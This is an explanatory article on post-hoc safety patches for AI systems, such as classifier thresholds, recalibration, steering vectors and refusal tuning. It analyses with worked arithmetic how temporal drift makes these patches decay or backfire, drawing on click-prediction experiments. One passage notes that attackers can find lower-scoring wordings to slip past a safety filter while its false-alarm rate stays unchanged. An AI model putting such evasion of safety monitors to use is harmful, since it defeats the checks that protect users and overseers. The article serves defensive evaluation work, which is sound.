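# Post-hoc safety corrections and temporal drift: how often they fail, and how to test them on later data

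## What is a post-hoc safety patch, and what does it assume?

A post-hoc safety patch is a correction that developers fit to past data and add to a finished AI system without retraining it from scratch. Products built on large language models have many such patches, including filters that block dangerous requests and settings that control how readily the model refuses. Developers fit each patch to data from one period, then apply it to inputs that arrive later.

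Suppose a company runs a filter that scores each prompt from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. In January, the company scores a thousand harmless prompts and sets the cut-off so that the filter blocks only the ten with the highest scores, because it is willing to block 1% of harmless prompts. In July, the filter still uses that cut-off. By then the users and the attackers' methods have changed, and perhaps the chatbot has too, but nobody has checked what share of harmless prompts the filter now blocks.

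The case is invented, but the procedure is ordinary. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds in this way for three released detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a document or web page for a model to read), then froze them and changed the inputs. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as

τ = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x in C }

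where C is the set of benign prompts, s(x) is the score of prompt x, α is the share of false alarms that the developer accepts, and Q is the quantile. With α = 0.01 the threshold τ sits at the 99th percentile of the benign scores. No attack enters the formula, so it promises nothing about the share of attacks that the filter will catch.

### Four kinds of patch

The January cut-off is the simplest kind of patch. It moves a threshold, the score at or above which a classifier flags an item, and changes nothing else in the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes classifiers that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set the thresholds of two such systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a stored collection of real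 chatbot exchanges. On production traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The error favoured users, who met fewer refusals than planned, but the stored conversations predicted the live rate poorly.

Some of these classifiers are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and misses. The threshold is therefore the same kind of patch as the January cut-off, but fitted by a different rule.

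Recalibration changes a model's scores instead of the cut-off, by fitting a map from raw scores to corrected probabilities. If only 80% of the prompts that score 0.9 turn out to be harmful, the map turns 0.9 into 0.8. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tried this on language models used as safety filters. It fitted one of its corrections on a single small set of prompts and applied it to every other dataset in the study, because some had no validation data of their own.

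A steering adjustment changes a model's activations while it writes. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe three steps: choose a concept, compute the direction in the activations that corresponds to it, and add that direction at certain layers. Some versions include an explicitly fitted number. The method in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) keeps a model in its usual assistant character by measuring how far its activations point along an "assistant" direction and increasing that value whenever it falls below a floor. The floor is the 25th percentile of the values in earlier conversations, which gave the best trade-off of the four percentiles the study computed. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, call repairs of this type safety patches and warn that a patch can block the exact prompts in its test but still let close variants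 through.

Developers can also tune the refusal rate directly. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model to begin every refusal with a special marker. The model refuses when the probability it assigns to the marker exceeds a threshold that the operator sets, so a lower threshold produces more refusals. Companies also tune refusals by customer. OpenAI gives security professionals it has vetted a lower rate of classifier-based refusals so that they can do work such as malware analysis.

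Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a borderline case of a post-hoc patch. When a classifier flags a biology question, the system passes the question from Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's own testing. This is a larger change than moving a threshold, but it did not involve retraining Fable 5 itself.

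### Why developers use them

Patches are quick to fit and can take little computation to run. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, timed recalibration for a system that predicts clicks on advertisements, which uses the same methods although it is not an AI safety system. Fitting, checking and applying the correction once took one to two seconds on twelve hours of data, about 1.9 million ad impressions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (the word fragment a language model processes at each step). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

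Retraining costs far more than a post-hoc patch and is hard to undo. Without a marker like the one Jain and colleagues used, a developer who wants a different refusal rate has to change the mix of refusals in the training data and retrain the model for each setting. Full fine-tuning can also make the model lose skills it had before, which Ostermann and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. A steering vector doesn't change the weights, so an operator can switch it off at once.

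Speed matters most around a launch. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and narrowed the block afterwards. The company said that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In June 2026, when discussing another set of Fable 5 safeguards, it told Fortune (2026) to expect "more false positives as we refine these classifiers" against new threats. Developers regard some patches as provisional, but nothing in the software forces anyone to revisit them.

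### Measuring a patch

Suppose the January filter scores 1,100 labelled prompts and, to keep the sums short, gives out only four different scores. The counts are invented.

| Score | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 890 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.30 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the classifier flags. With the threshold at 0.90, it is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, which is 40% at the same threshold. The two rates make up the filter's operating point. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 moves the operating point to an FPR of 3% and a TPR of 70%.

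AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. It measures ranking and does not depend on the threshold. The filter in the table has a high AUROC, 0.92, yet misses 60 attacks in 100 at its chosen setting. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR for each family of attacks at a stated low FPR, with AUROC as a supplement.

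Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The 0.60 row is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of its 50 prompts are harmful; the 0.90 row is overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over bins of predictions, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | mean prediction in bin b − observed frequency in bin b |

where n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the total. In the lowest-scoring row the scores imply 45 harmful prompts among 900, and there are 10, a gap of 35 prompts. The other rows add gaps of 10, 0 and 5, so ECE is 50/1,100, or 0.045.

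A filter can have a low ECE and still make dangerous errors. This filter scored ten attacks at 0.05, passing them as almost certainly safe, but ten items among 1,100 add less than 0.01 to ECE. Biswas proves that m confidently missed attacks among N items add at most m/N, which shrinks as benign traffic grows. In his tests on harmful instructions hidden in documents, one released detector had an ECE of 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over the attacks alone.

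### Three ways to recalibrate

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the scores on held-out data. In the notation of *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), it converts a raw score z to σ(az + b), where σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fit determines a and b.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never receives a lower probability, without requiring a particular curve. It produces a step function, which, applied to the table, would replace the four scores with the four observed shares. Liu cites earlier experiments in which it matched or beat Platt scaling once the fitting set passed roughly a thousand items, though that threshold depended on the model.

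Temperature scaling fits a single number T and divides every raw score by it before applying σ. A T above 1 pulls all the probabilities towards one half, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective.

Because each method preserves the order of the scores, apart from ties, AUROC hardly changes. In Liu's 48 applications to click data, the largest change was 0.0002. The operating point can still change substantially. If the staircase from the table is deployed while the threshold stays at 0.90, the filter flags nothing, because no corrected score exceeds 0.80. Resetting the threshold on the corrected scores does not guarantee the intended FPR on other data. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*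 (2026) reset it for classifiers that screen images, aiming at an FPR of 5% on the training data. After transfer to other data, its two calibrated pipelines had average FPRs of 17.4% and 19.5%.

### The shared assumption and how it breaks

All these patches assume that inputs x and their labels y (harmful or benign) will have the same joint distribution P(x, y) in future data as in the data used to fit them. They also assume that the model whose scores or activations they use will stay the same. Temporal drift is change over time in the inputs, the labels, the relation between them, or the model.

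Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(x), while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. The probes that Kramár and colleagues first trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones, which are common in production. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on curated benign prompts frequently exceeded their false positive rate (FPR) budgets on prompts from real users. Both findings concern AI safety systems, but they compare data from different sources, not from earlier and later months.

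The base rate P(y) can also change, so that harmful items become more or less common while each class looks the same as before. Base rates can change quickly. In the advertising logs that Liu used, 18.2% of impressions led to a click on Monday 27 October 2014, and 15.2% did the next day. If only the base rate changes, FPR and TPR stay the same, but calibrated probabilities become wrong.

Sometimes the meaning of a label changes, so P(y | x) changes too. This is usually called concept drift. Jain and colleagues observe that the criteria for refusing keep evolving. For example, on 7 August 2026 Anthropic changed which biology content it blocks in Fable 5, and many everyday health questions became allowed. After that change, a threshold fitted to July's labels would still have enforced the old boundary.

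Finally, the underlying model can change even if users and attackers behave the same way. This especially affects probes, because each one reads the activations of a particular model. Cunningham and colleagues used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 in their experiments, while the production system that guards the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads that model's activations. Steering vectors depend on the model in the same way.

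### Decay, backfire and the choice of test data

A patch decays when it loses part of the benefit it had on its fitting data. It backfires when it makes the system perform worse on later data than it would with no patch. Suppose recalibration lowers the January filter's ECE from 0.045 to 0.010, and the raw scores would still give 0.045 in July. If the patched filter's ECE is 0.030 in July, the patch has decayed, and if it is 0.060, the patch has backfired. Telling the two apart requires measuring the unpatched system on the same later data. This baseline is the raw scores for recalibration, the unsteered model for steering, and the original default cut-off for a changed threshold.

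A correction can backfire even when nothing dramatic has happened. In Liu's click data, one model's predictions were on average 0.71 percentage points too low in the last six hours of 28 October, then 0.31 points too high on 29 October. A correction fitted to those six hours raises the next day's predictions, which are already too high.

Whether a developer sees any of this in advance depends on the test data. A random holdout is drawn at random from the same period as the fitting data, while a temporal holdout comes entirely from after the last date of the fitting data. The date at which fitting stops and testing begins is called the origin, and a developer can repeat the test over several origins. For the January filter, a random holdout is another batch of January prompts, and the FPR on it will be close to 1%. That confirms that the company set the threshold properly for January, but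 it doesn't show what the FPR will be in July.

Liu compared the two tests on the click data. A logistic regression model had an ECE of 0.0051 on a random holdout and 0.0092 on the nearest later day, so the random holdout understated the later error by nearly half. Moving the origin by one day gave much the same ratio. For two neural networks, the ratio varied with the origin and the random seed used in training, and for one of them the error was sometimes larger on the random holdout. A developer therefore cannot apply a standard adjustment for drift to a random-holdout figure.

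## How does a correct patch become wrong?

A patch that fits January's data perfectly can still fail in July because it contains numbers calculated from that data, such as a percentile of the scores, a base rate or an average error. If those numbers have changed by July, simple arithmetic gives the size of the failure.

### When the scores move

Let a filter give benign prompts normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful prompts scores with a mean of 3.17 and the same spread. These figures are invented. For any normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of scores at or above a threshold τ is

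share flagged = 1 − Φ((τ − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 80%.

If every score rises by 0.5, perhaps because a probe reads the activations of a new model, the threshold sits only 1.83 standard deviations above the benign mean, and the FPR is 3.4%. If the scores also spread out to a standard deviation of 1.2, the distance shrinks to (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2, or about 1.53 standard deviations, and the FPR is 6.4%. The filter then blocks more than six times as many harmless prompts as when the developer approved it, although neither the filter nor its threshold has changed.

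AUROC gives no warning of this. For two normal distributions it equals

AUROC = Φ((μ_harmful − μ_benign) / √(σ²_harmful + σ²_benign))

Before the change, the fraction is 3.17 / 1.41, or 2.24. If the harmful scores undergo the same shift and stretch, their mean becomes 0.5 + 1.2 × 3.17 = 4.30, and the fraction is 3.80 / 1.70, again 2.24. AUROC is 0.99 both times. It would stay the same even if the scores weren't normally distributed, because adding a constant to every score and multiplying by a positive number never changes which of two prompts scores higher. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) also uses the mean and spread of the benign scores to model how a probe's FPR changes when developers update the underlying model.

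In this example the TPR rises to 95% along with the FPR, so the harm falls on users, who get more wrongful refusals. A shift the other way is harder to notice. If every score falls by 0.5, the FPR drops to 0.2% and the TPR to 63%. Users see fewer refusals and have less to complain about, while the share of attacks that get through nearly doubles.

The damage also depends on how strict the target was.

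| Intended FPR | Threshold | FPR after the mean rises to 0.5 | FPR after the standard deviation also rises to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 12.6% | 17% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.48% | 1.5% |

The same drift multiplies a 5% rate by about three and a 0.1% rate by about fifteen, because a normal curve drops by a larger proportion with each step further into the tail. Real scores may not follow a normal curve, so the multiples will differ in practice. Still, developers of safety filters often work far out in the tail, as Anthropic did with its 0.1% target.

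Benign traffic can also change on its own, for instance when a chatbot gains users who write longer or stranger prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues use "calibration transfer" to mean a threshold's ability to keep its intended FPR from one benign population to another. If only the benign scores shift and spread out, the FPR in the example is again 6.4% and AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.96, which most developers would still consider excellent.

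A threshold failure caused by scores shifting and stretching is easy to fix once someone has found it. Setting τ to 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.33 = 3.30 restores both the 1% FPR and the 80% TPR. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which studies laser-based car detection rather than AI safety filters, reaches the same conclusion about thresholds carried from one operating condition to another. A new threshold compensates for values that have moved along the scale, but not for weaker separation between correct and wrong detections.

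### When harmful prompts become rarer

A filter's flags can become much less reliable when the base rate of harmful prompts falls, even if its error rates stay the same. With the same 1% FPR and 80% TPR, if 1% of 100,000 prompts are harmful, the filter flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and 990 of the 99,000 benign ones, so about 45% of its flags are correct. If only 0.1% are harmful, it flags 80 harmful prompts and 999 benign ones, and about 7% of its flags are correct. A reviewer who reads every flag then sees about twelve false alarms for each real attack, up from about one.

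The calculation is shortest in odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. With π for the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

odds that a flagged prompt is harmful = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

A flag multiplies the odds by 80 whatever the base rate, so a tenfold fall in the base rate cuts the odds after a flag about tenfold. To get back to 45% of flags being correct at the same TPR, the developer would need an FPR of about 0.1%. With the normal scores above, a threshold of 3.09 achieves that FPR, but it lowers the TPR to 53%, so only 35% of flags are correct.

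A formula can adjust recalibrated probabilities to the new base rate. Let π_s be the base rate in the fitting data and π_t the later one. Then

new odds = old odds × [π_t / (1 − π_t)] / [π_s / (1 − π_s)]

When 10% of prompts are harmful, a prompt with a calibrated probability of 0.5 has odds of 1. If the base rate falls to 2%, the odds should be multiplied by (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.184, which lowers the probability to 0.16. A probability of 0.9 should fall to 0.62. An operator who keeps the old calibration map and blocks everything at or above 0.5 is now blocking prompts whose real chance of being harmful is as low as 16%.

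*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) states that the formula assumes the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. If it does, a prompt still provides the same evidence about its class, and only the starting odds need replacing.

They also simulated a fall in the base rate from 50% to 10%, using artificial data built to satisfy the assumption. A correction fitted to 1,000 examples from before the change had a mean squared error of 0.019 against the true probabilities afterwards. Refitting from scratch on 100 labelled examples from after the change raised the error to 0.051, because so few examples support only a handful of bins, and each bin groups very different scores together. Keeping the old correction and applying the formula, with the new base rate estimated from the new labels, reduced the error to 0.0034. A small labelled sample may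 therefore be better used to estimate the base rate than to refit the correction.

The formula does harm if someone applies it to the wrong kind of drift. A developer without fresh labels might infer the base rate from F, the share of traffic that the filter flags:

π = (F − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This works if FPR and TPR still have their old values. But if every score rises by 0.5, as before, and 0.1% of traffic is harmful, the filter flags about 3.4% of traffic, nearly all of it benign. With the old rates of 1% and 80%, the formula then gives a base rate of about 3%, roughly thirty times the true rate. If the filter was calibrated when 1% of traffic was harmful, the developer would raise every probability when they should lower it.

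### When the old error has gone

Recalibration often removes a bias, the average prediction minus the observed rate. Write b_s for the bias in the fitting data and b_t for the bias that the unpatched system has later. Subtracting b_s leaves a bias of b_t − b_s, so the patch backfires, as far as bias is concerned, exactly when

|b_t − b_s| > |b_t|

Squaring both sides and cancelling gives b_s² > 2 b_s b_t, and dividing by b_s² gives b_t / b_s < 1/2. A correction therefore backfires if the bias has changed sign, disappeared, or shrunk to less than half of what the correction removes. Liu proposed this inequality as a rule for predicting harm and tested it on the advertising data.

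The table shows how the cases differ, using the biases Liu recorded in those data, in percentage points. Each correction comes from the six hours before the day in question. DeepFM is one of the study's two neural networks.

| Model and day | Bias in the six hours before | Bias on the day | Ratio | Bias left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFM, 29 October | +0.34 | +1.14 | 3.4 | +0.80 |
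| DeepFM, 28 October | +0.71 | +0.46 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| Logistic regression, 30 October | −1.34 | −0.58 | 0.43 | +0.76 |
| Logistic regression, 29 October | −1.01 | +0.07 | −0.07 | +1.08 |

On 28 October the correction overshoots but still reduces the bias. On 30 October subtracting the old bias leaves a larger bias than making no correction, even though the model errs in the same direction as the evening before. On 29 October logistic regression needed almost no correction, and the subtraction would create a bias of more than a percentage point.

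A developer can lower the risk by removing only part of the measured bias. By the same algebra, a patch that subtracts a fraction λ of b_s backfires when b_t / b_s < λ/2. Removing half the bias therefore backfires only if the bias has fallen below a quarter of its old size or changed sign. However, a partial patch helps less when the old bias persists, and any λ above zero still backfires if the bias changes sign.

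The inequality counts overestimates and underestimates equally, but they have different consequences in a safety filter. If a filter's probabilities were 5 points too high in January and would be 2 points too high in July without correction, the January correction leaves them 3 points too low in July, so the filter blocks too little instead of too much. The inequality also applies only to the average. A recalibration map changes high and low scores by different amounts, so it can improve the average and still make the probabilities worse in the range where the operator blocks.

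### When the label no longer follows the score

The failures so far mostly preserve the order of the prompts, so a better number can fix them. A change in which prompts count as harmful can disturb that order. For example, the January filter with four possible scores receives the same prompts in July, but the company has changed its policy and now permits most of the requests that score 0.60 and forbids some that score 0.30. The counts are again invented.

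| Score | Prompts | Harmful under January's policy | Harmful under July's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 900 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

With the threshold at 0.60, the FPR rises from 3% to 5% and the TPR falls from 70% to 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 catches 90% of harmful prompts but blocks 11% of benign ones. The operator would do better to block the prompts at 0.30 and 0.90 and pass those at 0.60, for an FPR of 7% and a TPR of 80%. No threshold can produce that rule, even after Platt scaling, temperature scaling or isotonic regression, because none of these methods ranks a score of 0.30 above a score of 0.60. Isotonic regression would give the prompts at 0.30 and 0.60 the same probability, 50 out of 150, or 33%, which is well calibrated for the two groups combined but can't distinguish between them.

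A map that reversed the two scores would fix this example but could fit noise in other cases. No map can separate two prompts with the same score, so if the new policy distinguishes between prompts that the filter has always scored alike, the developer has to retrain the classifier or give it new inputs. Even in this example, AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.91, so it gives little warning of the problem.

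Attackers can cause a similar loss by finding wordings that score lower. In the example with normally distributed scores, if the mean harmful score falls from 3.17 to 1.5 while benign scores stay the same, the FPR stays at 1% but the TPR drops from 80% to 20%. A test on benign prompts alone would not detect this drop. To catch 80% of harmful prompts again, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 0.66, which would block a quarter of benign prompts.

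Liu measured how much a monotone map can add in a different setting, a simulated advertising auction. A bidder who knew in advance which impressions would be clicked earned 1.75 to 1.97 times as much as one using the models' raw predictions. The best monotone map, fitted in hindsight to each test day's own labels, beat the raw predictions every time, but only by a tiny amount. The rest of the gap came from ranking information that the scores didn't contain.

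### What the past cannot supply

*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither more history nor a cleverer fitting method can remove all of the error behind these failures. The paper is about predicting stock returns, but its theorem covers any bounded quantity predicted from shifted history.

They measure a shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let V be an upper limit on the distance between the present and every period in the training window, let n be the number of training examples, and let outcomes lie between −1 and 1. Excess error is the mean squared gap between a model's predictions and the best possible ones. In the worst case, any method has an expected excess error of at least a constant times

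(excess error of the best model in the chosen class) + 1/n + V

More data reduces 1/n and does nothing to V.

The proof of the last term uses two possible futures with an identical past. In the past, every input has outcome 0, including a rare type that makes up a share p of the data. The inputs stay the same in both futures, but the outcome for the rare type is always 1 in one future and always −1 in the other. Each future lies at a distance p from the past. A method that learns only from the past must make the same prediction, a, for the rare type in both futures. Its error is p(a − 1)² in one and p(a + 1)² in the other. These average p(a² + 1), so at least one of them is p or more. If the rare type makes up 10% of the data, the worst-case error is at least 0.1, even with a billion past examples.

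This applies to the worst case within a distance V, and ordinary drift may do much less harm. For example, a base rate that falls every weekend is a real shift, but anyone who knows the pattern can allow for it.

Capponi and colleagues also proved an upper limit with the same three parts, for models fitted by minimising squared error. They assume that examples are independent within and between periods, which they acknowledge simplifies real markets. It would also simplify attack traffic, since attackers copy prompts that work. The upper limit explains why a longer fitting window can make the fit worse. In one of their examples, the true relation drifts by a fixed step each period, and one observation arrives per period. With a step of 0.01, and ignoring constants, a linear model fitted to k periods has a sampling error of 1/k and a drift error of 0.01k, so the sum is smallest at k = 10.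 A more flexible model needs more data and does best with about 16 periods, which means using older observations. By the same reasoning, isotonic regression should need a longer window, with older data, than Platt scaling, which is less flexible.

Even a quantity that would be easy to correct may be impossible to predict. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Correct Distribution Drift in Temporal Graph Generation?*, studied models that generate the next state of a changing network, such as a record of who emails whom. Let q_t be the current frequency of some feature of the network, and let q̂_t be any estimate of it from earlier observations. Then

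E[(q_t − q̂_t)²] ≥ E[Var(q_t | past)]

The right-hand side is the variance that remains in q_t given the whole past. The inequality needs no assumption about the form of the distribution. If the past determines the present, that variance is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

Suppose a filter's monthly bias averages zero over the long run, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of c between one month and the next. Without correction, the mean squared bias is 1. Subtracting last month's bias makes it 2(1 − c), which is worse whenever c is below one half. With c = 0.3, the full correction gives 1.4. Subtracting only 30% of last month's bias gives 1 − c², or 0.91, the lowest possible with a linear correction based on last month's bias.

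Following a trend is no escape unless the trend is strong. Li and colleagues compared reusing the latest value with extending the latest change by one more step. If the changes have mean μ, variance v and correlation ρ from one step to the next, and these stay constant over time, extending the trend wins only when

μ² > v(1 − 2ρ)

In all five conditions, successive changes tended to go in opposite directions (ρ between −0.29 and −0.11), and there was little overall trend. Extending the trend gave errors 1.27 to 1.51 times as large as those from reusing the last value.

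In the paper's experiments, a correction that used the true current frequencies removed 60% of the error, so the drift was correctable in principle. The paper reports that the best correction based on past observations recovered only 5.7% of that gain, and that longer histories did not help. A later comparison in the paper leaves some doubt about the exact share. The error there is 0.102 without correction, 0.088 with the past-only correction and 0.047 with the true frequencies, which implies a recovery of about a quarter. On either figure, most of the gain required knowing the current frequencies.

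These measurements come mainly from one type of network generator, so we can't tell from them how predictable the drift in chatbot traffic is. The theorem limits only corrections that rely on the past record of the same stream. Li and colleagues suggest that outside information, such as calendars and announcements, could help. For a safety filter, such information would include the release date of a new model, the text of a new policy, or a set of labelled prompts from the current month.

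## How often does recalibration make later predictions worse?

In Liu's advertising data, about a third of the recalibrations fitted to the previous six hours made later predictions worse. Other researchers found corrections that helped in most of the cases they tested, so there is no single backfire rate. The systems in this section predict clicks, deaths after surgery, loan defaults, electricity prices and similar outcomes, and none is an AI safety filter. These outcomes become known without extra work, so researchers can easily test a correction on data from after the period used to fit it.

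### Ten days of clicks

Liu used a public log from the company Avazu of 40.4 million mobile ad impressions from 21 to 30 October 2014, about 17% of which led to a click. Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2, on five days of the log and tested them on each of the next four days. Liu then moved the training and test days forward by one day to get a second origin. Liu trained every model three times, with different random seeds, to see which results would repeat.

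For each test day, Liu fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to the six hours just before it. For the day after training, Liu used the first six hours for fitting and the other eighteen for testing. No correction was fitted to data from the period it was tested on. Three models, four days, two origins and two methods make 48 applications per seed.

Recalibration raised the expected calibration error (ECE) in 16, 14 or 17 of the 48 cases, depending on the seed. The worst case was logistic regression on 29 October at the first origin, where Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.0054 to 0.0112 and isotonic regression raised it to 0.0100. The best case was DCN-v2 on 27 October, where isotonic regression cut the ECE by 61%, from 0.0098 to 0.0038. For logistic regression on 26 October, the ECE fell by 60%.

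The overall rate was similar for all three seeds, but which neural network applications backfired depended on the seed. For logistic regression, the same eight of 16 applications backfired every time. For the two neural networks combined, between six and nine of 32 applications backfired, and in 25 of the 32 the change was too small or too variable to distinguish from seed noise. The overall rate of "about a third" therefore averages a stable rate of one half for logistic regression and a lower, less certain rate for the neural networks.

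A shortage of data is unlikely to be the main cause, because each six-hour slice contained at least 620,000 impressions and Platt scaling estimates only two parameters.

### Predicting the backfires

The rule in the previous section predicts that a correction will backfire when subtracting the old bias would leave a larger one. With the first seed, this rule classified 42 of the 48 applications correctly, compared with 32 for always predicting that the correction would not backfire. All ten applications it flagged did backfire. The six backfires it missed mostly had little bias or little error to begin with.

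With the second seed, the rule did even better, getting 46 right against 34. With the third, it got 33 against 31, and at the first origin it did worse than always predicting no harm. So a change in bias explains most of the backfires in two of the three training runs. The rule also needs the next day's bias, which nobody has when they deploy the correction.

Liu therefore looked for a warning sign that a developer could measure in advance. The main candidate was the model's ECE in the fitting hours, and a gate applied isotonic regression only if this ECE was above a cut-off. Liu chose the cut-off at the first origin and tested it unchanged at the second. The table gives the mean ECE over all models and test days for the first seed.

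| Policy | First origin | Second origin |
|---|---|---|
| Never recalibrate | 0.0076 | 0.0083 |
| Always use isotonic regression | 0.0064 | 0.0081 |
| Always use Platt scaling | 0.0074 | 0.0075 |
| Use isotonic regression only when the gate opens | 0.0063 | 0.0082 |

At the second origin, the gate did slightly worse than recalibrating every time. The ECE in the fitting hours correlated only weakly with the ECE on the test day (about 0.39), and with only twelve model-days at each origin, even the sign of the correlation is uncertain. Liu also tried gates based on the direction or size of the bias. Two of the four beat unconditional isotonic regression at both origins, but by margins within seed noise.

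At both origins, recalibrating every time gave a lower mean ECE than never recalibrating, because the gains outweighed the backfires. A lower mean can justify recalibrating every time, but it doesn't show the days on which doing so does harm. The better method also changed between origins. A developer who chose isotonic regression because it did better at the first origin would have lost most of the available gain at the second.

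### How much recent data to use

Liu then repeated the test with fitting slices of different lengths, leaving out the day right after training because a longer slice there would use up part of the test data. That left 36 applications per seed, 12 of them for logistic regression.

| Length of slice | Median impressions | Backfires out of 36, by seed | Logistic regression, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
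| 1 hour | 0.09 million | 15, 15, 18 | 7, 6, 7 |
| 3 hours | 0.28 million | 16, 16, 20 | 8, 8, 8 |
| 6 hours | 0.74 million | 13, 14, 17 | 8, 8, 8 |
| 12 hours | 1.86 million | 4, 5, 3 | 2, 1, 1 |
| 24 hours | 3.83 million | 9, 11, 11 | 5, 6, 6 |

Going from one hour to six barely helped. At 12 hours, backfires fell by about two-thirds or more, and isotonic regression lowered the mean ECE from 0.0076 to 0.0043 at the first origin and from 0.0090 to 0.0058 at the second. At 24 hours, backfires rose again.

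A longer slice contains more impressions and also covers more of the day. To separate these effects, Liu drew random samples from the twelve-hour slice, each the same size as the one-hour slice, or about 5% of the full number of impressions. These samples kept 88% of the full slice's advantage over a single hour. Recalibrating on them backfired in 4, 7 and 4 of 36 applications, close to the full slice's 4, 5 and 3. Covering more hours therefore mattered much more than having more impressions. Liu suggests that impressions from the same hour share that hour's peculiarities, so a million from one evening may count as only a few independent observations of the coming day.

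The rebound at 24 hours is harder to explain. Liu fitted corrections to four separate six-hour windows from the previous day. The evening correction made predictions worse in 13 of 36 applications, the afternoon correction in 8, the morning correction in 19 and the night correction in 15. Age alone can't explain this, since the afternoon data were older than the evening data but worked better. However, age and time of day changed together across the windows, and the afternoon window also had the most data, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

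The twelve-hour result is promising but doesn't yet establish a general rule. Twelve hours was the best of five lengths tried on the same ten days, and the two origins share most of those days. A developer who adopted it because of this table would be choosing the setting on the same data used to test it. With the first seed, recalibration also made later predictions worse for five applications at every length Liu could test for them.

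### Time, test splits and profit

Predictions did not get worse with each day since training, as they should if drift builds up steadily. At the first origin, the ECE of the logistic regression averaged 0.0091, 0.0116, 0.0082 and 0.0057 on the four successive test days. At the second origin, it was lowest on the third day and highest on the fourth. More recent training data did not reliably help either. On 29 October, the model trained up to 26 October had a higher ECE (0.0073) than the model trained up to 25 October (0.0057).

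Random holdouts still made calibration look too good on most days. Across all 24 combinations of model, test day and origin, ECE was lower on the random holdout than on the temporal one in 22, 20 and 23 cases, depending on the seed. A developer could not have spotted the problem from ranking scores alone. On the nearest day at the second origin, AUROC was almost the same on both holdouts, but the logistic regression's ECE still showed the gap described in the opening section.

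These errors had little effect on profit in Liu's simulated auctions, where each bid is proportional to the predicted chance of a click and the highest bidder wins but pays the competing price. Recalibration changed profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%. In 40 of the 48 applications, profit rose when the ECE fell or fell when the ECE rose.

This is because, under the auction's rules, a slightly wrong bid changes the result only when the competing price lies between the wrong bid and the right one, and in those auctions the impression is worth about what it costs. Systems that use the probabilities directly, for example to forecast a budget, don't have this protection, and Liu didn't test any.

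### Other failures

Researchers already knew that recalibration could fail on changed data. As Liu recounts, Ovadia and colleagues reported in 2019 that calibration got worse as test data moved further from the training data, and that recalibrating on the original data did not prevent it. Such studies mostly used artificial changes to the data. In 2020 Pan and colleagues split the Avazu log by date and found that Platt scaling and isotonic regression made calibration worse within categories of ads. Liu added a count of how often recalibration fails from one day to the next.

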